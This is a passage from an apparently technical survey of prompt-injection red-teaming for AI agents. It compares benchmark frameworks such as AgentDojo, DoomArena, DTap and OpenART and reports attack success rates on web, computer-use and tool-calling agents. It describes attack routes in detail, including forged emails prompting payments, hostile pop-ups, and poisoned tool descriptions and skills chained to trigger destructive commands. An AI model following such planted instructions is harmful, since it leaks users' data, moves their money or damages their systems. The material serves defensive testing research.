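AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. It stores the state of each environment as ordinary program objects. The workspace, for example, consists of an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive, all filled with invented data. The agent's 74 tools are Python functions that read or change these objects. When the agent sends an email, the function changes the simulated mailbox and no real message goes out.

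Each user task has a prompt, a check and a list of tool calls that would solve the task. The check is code that examines the agent's answer and the environment before and after the run. The tool calls show which data the agent will have to read, which helps an attacker place text where the agent will see it. An injection task describes the attacker's goal and has its own check.

Some fields in an AgentDojo environment, such as the body of an email, are placeholders for hostile text. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment, which defines the attacker's goal. AgentDojo passes that goal to an attack function, which returns a text for each placeholder, and the agent then starts on the user's request. The workspace environment has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which make 240 tests. The other three environments bring the total to 629 in the original release.

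AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this as a baseline for whether the goal is achievable. If an agent can't complete the goal even when the user asks for it, its failure to complete it under attack doesn't show that it resisted.

To connect an agent, a researcher writes one function that accepts the user's instructions, the list of tools and the environment. This is easy for an experimental agent, and so is swapping the model backend. A finished product like Claude Code has its own loop and tools, so the researcher would have to take it apart to fit it into this function, and would then no longer be testing the agent that people use.

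AgentDojo is also limited to testing agents in its own environments. Boisvert and colleagues object that it doesn't connect to benchmarks AI developers already use, such as WebArena for web agents. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their framework. People had to write the tasks and checks by hand, and the first version had no images. It also didn't cover users who give an agent several tasks in a row without clearing its context, so it couldn't test attacks that take effect only when a suitable later task comes up.

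Researchers still use AgentDojo, partly because its checks take little compute to run. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used all four of its environments to compare 13 models from six providers. By June 2026, AgentDojo had grown to more than 900 task combinations.

### DoomArena: a wrapper around an existing environment

DoomArena, which ServiceNow Research released in April 2025, relies on a convention from reinforcement learning. Many test environments for agents have a `reset` function, which starts a new run and returns the first thing the agent sees, and a `step` function, which carries out the agent's next action and returns what the agent sees next.

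DoomArena's attack gateway is a wrapper with the same two functions. When the experiment calls step, the gateway gets the next piece of content from the attack, inserts it into the environment, and returns an observation that may now contain it. The experiment's code doesn't need to change, because the wrapper accepts the same calls as the original environment. Boisvert and colleagues built one gateway for BrowserGym, which gives web agents access to eight benchmarks, and another for τ-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. The BrowserGym gateway works with AgentLab, a program for running web agent experiments, so it can use AgentLab's logging and recovery of interrupted experiments.

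The attack is a separate piece of software that only produces content. The simplest kind returns a fixed series of texts, one per step. A more advanced kind could be a language model that chooses its next attempt based on the conversation so far. The three-field attack configuration described earlier links an attack to a component and to a success filter, the code that checks whether the attack worked.

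Suppose a tester has an attack meant to obtain a shopper's name and ZIP code. For a web agent, the tester could name product reviews as the attackable component:

1. The experiment calls reset, and the gateway opens the test shop's website.
2. The agent moves to a product page, which the experiment passes on as a call to step.
3. The gateway gets the hostile text from the attack and puts it in a review on that page.
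4. The agent reads the page and chooses its next action.
5. The success filter checks whether the browser has gone to the attacker's web address.

The shopper's details could leak as part of the web address. A filter that checks only the destination would also count visits that leaked no details, so a careful tester would inspect the whole address.

For a tool-calling agent in τ-bench, the tester would keep the attack and change the other two fields. The attackable component would be the product catalog, and the success filter would check whether the shopper's details have reached the attacker. When the agent looks up an item, the gateway would return a catalog entry that includes the hostile text. The attack can stay the same even though this version has no page or browser, because the gateway delivers it.

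In practice, attacks are not fully separate from their environments. Boisvert and colleagues wrote the hidden text of their pop-up attack to imitate how AgentLab presents web pages to the model. The tool-calling gateway could deliver the same text, but it would look out of place in a product catalog. A low success rate there might only mean that the attack was written for a different harness. A general-purpose tool should therefore record which harness an attack was designed for and let the attack adjust its format to each target.

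Once a gateway exists, adding a new threat model takes only a few lines of code. Boisvert and colleagues also sketch a gateway that plants content in the user's files in OSWorld, an environment for agents that operate a desktop computer. But a gateway can attack only the components its author has connected to it. A gateway alone also won't fix weaknesses in the underlying environment, such as failing to restore the starting state properly or allowing traffic to the real internet.

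A gateway also works only if the experiment controls the agent's loop. BrowserGym, for example, receives each action through its `step` method, which a commercial browser agent never calls because it acts on pages directly.

### DTap: copies of real services

DTap, from May 2026, leaves the agent unchanged and replaces the services it uses. Chen, Liu and colleagues built more than 50 simulated environments in 14 domains, including email, payments, travel and medicine. Each has a database, a web interface for people and browser agents, and an MCP server for agents that call tools. The largest have more than 40 web pages and more than 50 tools. The pages copy the structure of the real services' pages, because some web agents read a page's underlying code instead of a screenshot.

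The MCP tools return results in the same format as the originals, which should help findings carry over to the real services. The PayPal tools follow PayPal's own toolkit, but where a company had no official MCP server, as with Gmail, the team copied a widely used community version. An agent that reaches Gmail through a different server would see different tool descriptions in the test than in real use.

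Four properties make the copies suitable for repeated attacks:

- Each environment keeps its state while the agent works, so an early action can affect a later one.
- A reset function can put an environment into any saved state, or snapshot, including one where an attack is already under way.
- The same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Many tests can run at once in containers (isolated software packages), without one test seeing another's data.

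Repeatable transitions apply only to the environment, so if a replayed attack ends differently, the tester can blame the agent and not the mailbox.

In one of DTap's published examples, a customer relations assistant has access to Salesforce, Gmail and PayPal. The user asks it to read recent emails, look up the information a customer wants, and reply. A setup script first resets the three services and fills them with realistic records. The red-teaming tool then adds a forged email thread in which the user seems to have agreed to pay $2,500 to an outside address.

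The tool plants this thread through an injection server, which is separate from the MCP server that the assistant uses. Each environment has its own injection server, and each tool on that server corresponds to one place where hostile content could enter. A configuration file lists the injection tools that the attacker may use. In this example the attacker may not touch the user's prompt, but may send email, alter tool descriptions and skills, and add certain records to Salesforce. The file can also set whether hostile text goes before the original content, after it or in its place. This design implements surface control directly, because the attacker has no tool for attacks that the threat model rules out.

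How realistic the attacker's permissions are depends on the judgment of whoever writes them. Chen, Liu and colleagues say that an attacker could plausibly post a comment on a public website, but not write to a company's internal ticketing system. Yet their example also lets the attacker add notes and call records to Salesforce, although employees would normally enter these. The published attack uses only the email, so it would still be possible under stricter permissions.

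After the run, the judge queries the simulated services. The user's task counts as complete if the assistant's reply contains the customer's billing city and the invoice amount. The attack counts as successful only if PayPal shows a payout to the attacker for the right amount, with the status "completed". If the assistant started the payout but it didn't go through, the judge reports a partial result, which helps the attack generator on its next try.

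DTap has built-in support for five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenClaw. Chen, Liu and colleagues expect closed products such as the ChatGPT Atlas browser to connect through MCP too. Their main experiments cover four harnesses, none of which is a commercial browser.

### OpenART: one scenario and an adapter for each agent

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a scenario that isn't tied to any particular agent. The scenario has an ordinary task, files and services to work with, and a safety contract that the agent never sees. In one example, an operations manager wants a weekly report on changes to a cloud platform. The agent must read the approved records and publish the report without exposing the protected ones. The safety contract lists the protected files and certain marked phrases inside them, and a program checks anything the agent publishes for those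 phrases.

A language model, called the planner, writes these scenarios. It picks tools and skills from a collection of more than 500,000, works out a sequence of steps that would complete the task, and creates the files and the evaluator. OpenART then tests the evaluator on made-up outcomes, including a safe success, an unfinished task and a report that leaks a protected phrase. Scenarios that fail go back to the planner for repair. This process produced 10,513 scenarios, and a human audit found 99.3% of the sampled evaluators correct.

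This largely solves AgentDojo's problem with handwritten tasks, but the 50 work areas vary the tasks much more than the kinds of harm. The planner's instructions require the unsafe outcome to be private material appearing in a public output, which excludes harms such as a payment to a stranger or a deleted folder.

An adapter turns the scenario into a form that a particular agent can use. It starts the unmodified agent and puts each piece of content where that agent normally reads it. For example, standing instructions might go into CLAUDE.md for one agent and AGENTS.md for another. Each of the 15 agents, most of which are used for programming, has its own adapter.

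The adapter also controls what the attacker may change. OpenART recognizes eight attack surfaces: workspace files, standing instructions, skills, tools, MCP servers, short-term memory, the agent's current plan and long-term memory. In each round, the attacker proposes a set of changes, and a rule called a projection decides which of them take effect. With the notation slightly simplified, it is:

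mₜ = Πᵣ(Δₜ) = { ψᵣ(a) : a ∈ Δₜ, v(a) ∈ V ∩ Vᵣ, pᵣ(a) ∈ Lᵣ(v(a)), νᵣ(a) = 1 }

Here r is the agent under test, Δₜ is the set of changes proposed in round t, and a is one of those changes. The rule applies three tests to each change:

- v(a) is the surface that the change would affect. It must be in V, the surfaces OpenART permits, and also in Vᵣ, the surfaces the adapter supports for this agent.
- pᵣ(a) is the exact place the change would go, such as a particular file. It must be in Lᵣ(v(a)), the approved places for that surface on this agent.
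- νᵣ(a) is a final validity check, which equals 1 if the agent's software can accept the change.

The adapter, ψᵣ, takes every change that passes and converts it to the agent's own format. The result, mₜ, is the set of changes that OpenART actually makes. The whole procedure is called Πᵣ.

Suppose the attacker proposes a misleading workspace file, a malicious skill and a false note in long-term memory. If all three are otherwise valid, OpenClaw gets all three. The adapter for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has no access to long-term memory, so Codex gets only the file and the skill. Aider, another coding agent, gets only the file, because its adapter doesn't support skills either.

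Keeping the test within each agent's real interfaces complicates comparisons between agents. All 15 adapters support workspace files, instructions, tools and MCP servers, and 13 support skills. Only five support short-term memory, four support long-term memory and two support the agent's plan. No adapter supports all eight attack surfaces. A gap may mean that the agent lacks that feature or only that the adapter doesn't reach it, so an agent can look safer because the attacker had fewer ways in. A coverage report should list the missing surfaces beside each score.

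The projection also doesn't account for who could have made a change. A stranger can send an email, but rewriting an agent's plan requires much deeper access. To represent a particular attacker, the tester would have to restrict V to the surfaces that attacker could reach, much as DTap's configuration file does.

OpenART runs the attacker and the agent in separate containers, connected only by the projection. The task and safety contract stay the same in every round, but the environment changes, and each round starts from the state the last one left. This suits attacks that build up slowly. DTap's snapshots are better for finding which change caused a failure, because every attempt can start from the same state. A general-purpose tool needs to support both carrying state forward between attempts and resetting it to a snapshot.

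### Wrapping an environment or building a copy

| Framework | Source of the environment | How the agent connects | What is hard to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Its own simulated apps | A Python function | Finished products with their own loop |
| DoomArena | Existing test environments | The environment's reset and step functions | Agents that run outside those environments |
| DTap | Copies of more than 50 services | Mainly MCP | Agents without MCP, and long-term memory |
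| OpenART | Generated files and services | An adapter for each agent | Products whose files the tester can't edit |

Wrapping is the quickest way to get started. The tester gets working tasks, checks of ordinary performance and a group of agents that already run in the environment. New results are also easier to compare with published ones, because the tasks are the same apart from the attacks. But the tester can only attack what the environment contains. To test an attack that begins in an email and ends in a bank payment, someone has to find an environment with both or connect two that were not designed to work together.

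Using copies of the services gives the tester control of the whole attack route. DTap can include the email, the customer record and the payment in one test, then restore all three services. The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot require this kind of test.

Copies also differ from the real services in ways that can affect results. DTap's injection tool places a forged email directly in the inbox, whereas the real Gmail might send it to spam. A successful attack in the copy therefore shows what the agent does once it has the email, but not how often such an email would arrive. The real service may also have protections that the copy lacks, such as a delay on unusual payments. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that their results transfer to the real services because the interfaces match. That is a reasonable expectation, but confirming it would require testing the same agent on the copy and on dummy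 accounts with the real service.

### Connecting through MCP or through native adapters

With MCP, one connection works for many agents, so the tester can change the harness or the model backend and keep the same simulated mailbox. An agent that doesn't support MCP needs a different connection. If it uses a browser, DTap's web interfaces may work, provided the tester can direct the browser to them.

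MCP also covers only part of what an agent does. A coding agent may have a built-in command line or web-fetching tool, and neither has to go through an MCP server. If the tester replaces the mail server but leaves the built-in web tool connected, the agent can still reach the real internet. The network controls described earlier must therefore cover the whole agent, not just its MCP connections.

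Another gap is that DTap doesn't treat an agent's long-term memory as a separate attack surface, though it can plant content in prompts, tool descriptions, skills and the data held by services. OpenART can write to that memory on four agents because its adapters specify where those agents store it, but someone has to write an adapter for each agent and update it whenever the developer moves a file or changes a format.

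The two methods work well together. A tool could use MCP for mail, payments and other outside services, and a small adapter for each harness to handle skills, instructions and memory. OpenART already includes MCP servers among its eight surfaces, so the two can be combined.

A closed product that runs on its vendor's computers is harder to test because the tester can't wrap its loop or edit its memory files. If the product accepts outside MCP servers, the tester can at least connect it to simulated services. Otherwise, the tester has to open a test account, fill it with invented data, and send the hostile content through ordinary channels such as email. This can reveal a serious flaw, but the tester can't restore the product's internal state exactly or stop the vendor from updating the model during the test. Containment also depends partly on the vendor, because the agent runs on the vendor's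 live systems.

### What it costs to build

Chen, Liu and colleagues report that DTap and its benchmark took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus about $120,000 in AI model fees. Even at an assumed $50 an hour, the labor would cost $800,000, nearly seven times the model fees.

This averages about 2.4 hours and $18 for each of the benchmark's 6,682 tasks. The average is a poor estimate of the time and money needed to add one more service or task, because the total combines building the environments with designing goals, writing judges and checking attacks. A second team wouldn't have to repeat all of this work, since the platform is open source. It could start with the existing copies and build only the other services its agent needs.

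DoomArena avoids most of this work by using environments that others have already built. A company with one customer service agent and a suitable test environment would probably do better to write a gateway than to copy every service from scratch. OpenART has a language model do much of the scenario writing, but people still have to build the adapters and audit the results.

All these designs also need maintenance. A gateway can break when the environment beneath it changes. An adapter can put a hostile skill in a folder that the agent no longer reads, and a copied service can keep offering tools that the real one has replaced. The last two faults are easy to miss because the test still runs and may report that every attack failed. Before each test round, a tool should plant a harmless marker on every surface and confirm that the agent can read it.

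## Experiments on web and computer-use agents

A web agent works through a browser, while a computer-use agent operates a whole desktop, usually by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard. Both read pages where strangers can post text. In the latest experiments, current agents resist most fixed attacks, but many agents fail when the attacker can keep revising the text.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 38,675 web pages containing prompt injections. In 32,187 of them, the injection came from a real website that a deployed browser agent had visited. The researchers then attacked seven agents in a sandbox, using 1,024 tasks from the collection. The original injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When language models could rewrite the injection after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in all, the success rate rose to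 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

These rates depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, the rewritten attacks succeeded on 41% of tasks where the goal was to make the agent give the attacker's answer, but on only 8% of tasks where the goal was to make it change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. The gap supports CAISI's advice to report results for each attacker goal.

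In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) wrote attacks by hand from descriptions in earlier papers and tried them on eight self-hosted websites. None of 140 attacks on multi-step tasks worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, though with that many runs the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. An automated search that added random text to the attacks also failed, with five tries for each attack. These results are consistent with those from BrowseSafe++, where fixed attacks also did poorly and the successful attacker had many more tries.

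Saban also found that the high rates in earlier papers, from 42% to 98%, mostly come from models that are no longer available or from the most vulnerable model in each paper. In four of the six papers Saban audited, the main target had been retired and the attack text was never released, so nobody can repeat the test. A replayable record therefore has to include the attack text. Resistance in a browser also does not carry over to other kinds of agent. In a coding harness, handwritten malicious skills succeeded in up to 100% of runs on Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that had resisted every browser attack.

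### Refusing in chat, acting in a browser

In an early experiment, Kumar, Lau and colleagues compared the same models as chatbots and as browser agents (*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, 2025). They built BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks first released in 2024. The tasks are direct attacks, with requests such as posting a defamatory message or guessing someone's password. Each task has a chat version. For example, the chatbot only has to write a manipulative email, while the browser agent has to send it.

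GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The gap varied between models. Agents running on Claude 3 Opus attempted only 11% of the tasks, and those running on Llama 3.1 attempted only 10%.

Kumar and colleagues tested two possible explanations. To see whether long inputs weakened the models' refusals, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests. In a separate test, they gave the models dummy tools. The long page made a difference only for Gemini 1.5, and the models with tools behaved much like the chatbots. The team suspects that safety training had not covered the combination of long inputs and tool use found in real agents, but the experiment doesn't test this.

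A tool that tested GPT-4o only through chat would have missed at least 62 of the 74 tasks that the agent attempted. This strongly supports target access, because these failures appeared only when the model ran inside an agent. The models are now old, but Gupta and colleagues' 2026 comparison of chat and tool use, described earlier, also found unsafe actions after refusals in chat. However, the 74% is a rate of attempts. For most tasks, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether the agent had tried to cause harm, not whether it had succeeded.

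Asking a model to spot attacks is another poor substitute for testing the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed 15 models the same pages twice, once asking them to detect injections and once giving them an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection in the detection test.

### Banners and pop-ups

Boisvert and colleagues used DoomArena to put hostile advertisements on two self-hosted WebArena sites: a copy of Reddit with 114 tasks and an online shop with 192. They assumed the attacker had bought a banner, a pop-up or both. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against agents with no added defense. Both models tested are from 2024.

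| Attack | Model | Reddit copy | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | GPT-4o | 80.7% | 35.4% |
| Banner | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.5% | 40.6% |
| Pop-up | GPT-4o | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Pop-up | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.5% | 42.7% |
| Both | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 92.2% |
| Both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 97.4% |

Results differed greatly between sites. GPT-4o was more vulnerable to banners than Claude on Reddit, but less vulnerable in the shop. Claude also resisted most pop-ups in the shop, but failed almost every time when a banner appeared as well. A tool therefore needs to include several kinds of site and be able to combine attacks. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* found that agents were similarly sensitive to small changes in a page's interface or context. Its attacks diverted six models on 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

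The pop-ups also stopped the agents from completing any tasks on either site. Without an attack, the two agents completed only 21% to 26% of their tasks. In the shop, Claude followed the pop-up on fewer than half of the tasks, so the pop-up probably made some tasks fail even when Claude didn't follow it. A test that measured only attack success would miss these failures.

A guardrail running on GPT-4o reduced the success rate of every web attack to zero, but the agents still completed no tasks under attack because the guardrail aborted them. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agents' work would have succeeded.

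Liao, Jones and colleagues, whose own experiment appears below, object that DoomArena gives the attacker unrealistic control over the page. A forum user can post a comment but cannot add a pop-up. The attacker in Boisvert and colleagues' DoomArena test is an advertiser, so the test is realistic only for sites that let advertisers insert pop-ups. Surface control would let a tester turn off the pop-up for other sites.

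### Starting an attack and finishing it

An agent may start following an attacker's instructions but fail to complete the attacker's task. WASP, a 2025 benchmark, measures how often agents start and how often they finish. Its attacker can only do what an ordinary user could, such as posting a comment on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site for software projects. The attacker's goals include deleting a project and changing the user's email address. Depending on the model and harness, agents started following the attacker in 17% to 86% of the 84 cases, but finished the task in no more than about one case in six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started in 58% of cases and finished in 6%. Saban's list of published success rates includes the 58%, labeled as an intermediate step, but a reader who missed the label could easily mistake it for the rate of completed attacks.

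*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) studies attacks that start on a website and damage the user's computer. In one example, the user wants help installing some software, and the agent finds instructions on a forum. A hostile comment there presents a harmful command as the first step of the installation. The test environment combines a virtual machine (a simulated computer) running Ubuntu with copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. The 864 examples combine nine ordinary tasks, 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording.

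Scripts check whether the attacker reached the goal, and a language model judges whether the agent tried to reach it. In the main experiment, GPT-4o tried in 92% of examples and succeeded in 66%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in 64% and succeeded in 43%. Each example counts as a success if the attack worked in any of three runs, so single-run rates would be lower.

Stealing a file was especially difficult because the agent had to find the file on the computer and then send it out through a website. On the forum, no agent completed a theft, although GPT-4o tried in 88% of the cases. To test this attack, a red-teaming tool needs both a website to deliver the hostile comment and a desktop that holds the file.

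The main experiment placed agents directly on the page with the injection. Liao and colleagues then tested 50 of the most successful attacks with agents that had to find the page themselves. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate dropped from 100% to 50%, partly because the agent often failed to reach the page. Claude Opus 4.5 was better at navigating and completing tasks, and the attacks succeeded in 83% of its valid runs. With Opus 4.6, the rate was 50%, and the model recognized the injection in all the other runs. The 83% does not measure average risk, because the team chose attacks that already worked well.

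These results mean that a low attack success rate can come from the agent's incompetence, which a better model may remove. A tool should record whether the agent reached the hostile content, tried to follow it and finished the attacker's task. It should also repeat the tests whenever the operator changes the model. *SIR* (Xiong, He and colleagues) used 50 RedTeamCUA tasks to attack a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Handwritten attacks never succeeded, but an automated attacker reached a 28% success rate after three rounds of feedback.

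Attack success rates also depend on how users respond to approval requests. OpenAI's Operator asks the user to confirm important actions and pauses when it suspects an injection. Liao and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if one of these checks would have let the user stop it, and measured an attack success rate of 7.6%. When they simulated a user who approved everything, the rate was 31%. A red-teaming tool has to answer these requests, and its report should include whether the simulated user was careful or careless.

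### How an agent reads a page

Agents receive web pages in three main formats. HTML is the page's source code. The accessibility tree is a structured list of the page's text, buttons and labels, which browsers produce mainly for screen readers. A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it. Some harnesses combine these formats. Saban's agents, for example, received both a screenshot and the accessibility tree.

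An agent's input format affects its security. Liao and colleagues found that using the accessibility tree instead of screenshots could lower attack success, but could also make agents worse at their ordinary tasks. In the detection tests for BrowseSafe++, GPT-5.5 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on HTML but worse on the accessibility tree. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines how many attacks a model catches with how often its warnings are right, fell from 78 out of 100 on its best text format to 38 on screenshots.

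Chen, Zhang and colleagues moved or discarded any injection that didn't appear in all the formats. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out attacks that are visible in only one format, such as the DoomArena banners. Their instructions sit in a label meant for screen readers, so the agent finds them in the accessibility tree, while a person or an agent that uses only screenshots sees an ordinary advertisement.

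Other attacks rely on what is visible on the screen. *VPI-Bench* has 306 cases with malicious instructions embedded visually in copies of five widely used platforms. These instructions deceived computer-use agents at rates of up to 51% and browser agents up to 100% on certain platforms. Saban repeated 50 such tests on newer models. Pop-up overlays led to an attempted compromise in 1 of 30 runs, while hostile text in the page content did so in 5 of 20.

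Saban's harness cut the accessibility tree off after 4,000 characters, so an injection near the end of a long page might never have reached the model. To rule out truncation as the reason for the zero success rate, Saban also placed attacks at the top of the page, and those failed too.

A general-purpose tool should save exactly what the model received at each step and search it for the planted content. For screenshots, it should check the image itself, since text can be in the HTML but off the screen. If the content never reached the model, the run did not test whether the agent would resist it.

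### Logins, copied sites and changing pages

A real web agent often works in a browser where its owner is already logged in. An attack that changes an account setting needs that access, so an agent tested without it may look safe. In Saban's repeat of the VPI-Bench tests, login pages in the harness stopped most of the attempted compromises. In WASP, some harnesses started the agent already logged in, while another gave it a username and password to log in with. A tool should support both setups with dummy accounts and report which one it used.

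Copied websites keep agents away from real users but leave out parts of the real sites. Kumar and colleagues built 40 synthetic websites for 77 of their tasks and acknowledge that these have fewer elements than real ones. The other 23 tasks needed the live internet or websites with no real users, so the researchers watched the agents and were ready to step in. This supervision is practical for 23 tasks but not for thousands of automated attempts. RedTeamCUA uses a virtual machine from OSWorld. Its browser can open live sites, so Liao and colleagues had the agents use self-hosted copies instead.

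BrowseSafe++ gets closer to the real web by keeping the original injections, which show how attackers actually write, and rewriting the private details on the pages around them. It started with pages that a classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged, then kept those that language models also judged to contain an injection. The collection therefore lacks attacks that this process failed to detect.

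Pages also change while an agent is working. Some of Saban's attacks rewrote labels, filled in form fields or reacted when the agent typed. All 40 runs of this kind failed, but a tool that could only plant text before a run starts could not test such attacks. DoomArena's gateway could run them.

Unplanned changes to a test site can make the results inaccurate. Before exclusions, Saban had 158 attack runs, two of which counted as successes. Both involved checking a bank balance that had changed during the experiment, so the stored correct answer was out of date. Saban excluded that task, which left the 140 runs with no successes. A tool can avoid this problem by restoring the site before every attempt, as BrowseSafe++ does, and by having the judge read the correct balance from the restored database.

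## Experiments on tools, skills and memory

An agent that calls tools directly may never see a banner or a pop-up, but it can still read text written by an attacker. An attacker could send the payment assistant an email that the mail tool returns, publish a payment tool and write its description, or publish a skill containing instructions for paying invoices. If the assistant saves any of this text to its long-term memory, the attack can continue after the session ends.

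### Tool results, tool descriptions and skills

These channels require different kinds of access. Almost anyone can send an email. To change a tool's description, an attacker has to publish the tool or break into the server that provides it. To plant a malicious skill, the attacker has to get the owner to install it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues tested each channel in DTap, along with some combinations. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against three of their agents.

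| Channel | GPT-5.4 on OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Claude Code | Gemini 3 Pro on Google ADK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that tools return | 22.2% | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Tool descriptions | 41.7% | 31.4% | 63.4% |
| Skills | 83.3% | 27.8% | 83.3% |
| Data and descriptions | 53.5% | 32.1% | 65.0% |
| Skills and descriptions | 43.6% | 43.6% | 64.1% |

Attacks through planted data succeeded least often against all three agents. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that agents treat such data as external and place more trust in descriptions and skills. This is plausible, but each channel had its own tasks and attacker goals, which could also explain the difference. The skill results may also rest on only 18 tasks, since all three rates match whole numbers of successes out of 18 (15, 5 and 15). Every attack had already succeeded against GPT-5.1 on the OpenAI Agents SDK, so the rates measure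 how often successful attacks transfer to other agents.

Combining channels often helped the attacker. With GPT-5.2 on the OpenAI Agents SDK, the attack success rate rose from 50.1% with poisoned tool descriptions alone to 65.6% when the attacker could also plant data. But attacks that combined skills and tool descriptions succeeded less often than attacks using skills alone against two of the three agents in the table. In one DTap attack, a skill contained a destructive command, an altered tool description instructed the agent to use that skill when a certain word appeared, and an email contained the word. A tester who tried only the email would have missed the vulnerability.

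Surface control therefore requires a separate switch for each channel. To compare channels fairly, a tool should keep the user's task and the attacker's goal the same and change only the channel. It can then test combinations of channels that a single attacker could plausibly control.

DTap's agents reach their tools through MCP, so its tests of tool descriptions also cover poisoned MCP servers. Agents were more vulnerable in communication services such as Gmail and WhatsApp than in payment, shopping and travel services, where they often ignored even obvious attacks in tool descriptions, so a tester can't assume that a result from a simulated mail server will hold for a bank.

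A dishonest publisher can also leave the description alone and change what the tool does. In *OpenART*, Chen, Wang and colleagues call this capability rebinding. The tool looks the same and the agent follows the same plan, but the call does something else or sends its output elsewhere. A red-teaming tool that can edit only descriptions would miss this attack.

An attacker can also use several parts of a skill. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 155 attack cases based on 47 tasks, each case with its own rule-based check. The user's request can be harmless while the dangerous influence comes from the skill's instructions, local files, or files in the environment where the agent runs code. The attacks consistently led command-line agents to act unsafely, but the patterns of failure varied by harness and model. To run tests like these, a tool must be able to change a skill's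 supporting files as well as its main instructions. It should also log whether the agent loaded the skill.

### Business software and vague requests

AgentRedBench, which Dingeto and Leeney released in June 2026, simulates 24 business services, including Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Its attacker can write only to places such as emails, support tickets and notes in customer records. The attacks exploit details the user left out and rarely give the agent an explicit command. For example, when a user asks the agent to email a summary to the owner of an account, a planted note supplies a false address.

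In Dingeto and Leeney's tests on 215 scenarios, attack success ranged from 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. An ordinary sample of scenarios would give lower rates, because they kept only those of 1,731 candidates in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5. They also counted partial successes and allowed the attacker up to five attempts. They consider the ranking of the models more reliable than the rates, though Haiku's 79.5% is hard to compare with the others because they used Haiku to choose the scenarios.

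The user's wording made a large difference. Two types of attack meant to make the agent overstep an explicit limit, such as an instruction to update only the description of a ticket, succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model. A tool whose simulated users always give precise instructions would therefore make agents look safer than they are with real users, who are often vague.

Dingeto and Leeney also wrote 50 scenarios in which text planted in one service leads to a harmful action in another. These attacks succeeded 68% of the time against Haiku, the only model for which the paper reports a success rate without defenses. Like the attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, this result supports testing connected services together.

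Some instructions that an agent finds in files or messages are helpful. A software project may include a page on how to report a bug, and an agent that ignores it will do the job badly. Li, Wen and colleagues included such instructions in *AgentDyn* (2026), so a defense that discards all outside instructions will fail some of the user's tasks. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection defenses, AgentDyn has 560 attack cases and 60 user tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life. The user fully specifies only 18 of these tasks.

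Nearly all the defenses that had achieved almost perfect results on older benchmarks performed poorly on AgentDyn. The most extreme case was CaMeL, which needs detailed policies for each group of tasks. With CaMeL in place, no attack succeeded, but the agents completed none of the users' tasks. This is strong evidence for measuring utility.

### DoomArena's customer service agents

DoomArena's results for a malicious customer (2.7%) and a malicious product catalog (39.1%), mentioned earlier, both come from tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they differ in the tasks and the agent's strategy as well as in the threat model. The malicious customer was tested on 50 airline tasks, with an agent that called tools directly. The malicious catalog was tested on 115 retail tasks, with an agent that used ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. One caption in the paper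 by Boisvert and colleagues places both results in the airline environment, but the results table places the catalog result in the retail environment.

Most of the gap disappears with GPT-4o, where the same two setups gave 29.3% and 34.8%. To measure the effect of the attacker's position, a tester would have to place both attackers in the same shop, with the same agent and goal.

Boisvert and colleagues also tested a malicious customer and a malicious catalog together. Attack success was 70.8% against GPT-4o, counting only trials in which both attacks ran. Against Claude it was 39.5%, almost the same as when only the catalog was malicious. However, the agents did much less useful work, with Claude's success on ordinary tasks falling from 64.1% without an attack to 12.6% with both attackers present.

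An attack can also succeed without disturbing the user's task. When only the catalog was malicious, in 18% of runs Claude gave away the customer's details and still completed the customer's request. A tool should report such attacks separately, because users are least likely to notice them.

The full results also differ from the main table on DoomArena's guardrail. The main table lists the guarded GPT-4o agent at 2.0% attack success and 15.9% success on ordinary tasks, the figures given earlier for the guardrail. The appendix lists those figures for the smaller GPT-4o mini, and 8.7% and 48.1% for GPT-4o. Compared with the unguarded agent's 34.8% and 51.3%, the guardrail still stopped most attacks, and it reduced success on ordinary tasks far less than the main table suggests.

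### The three stages of a memory attack

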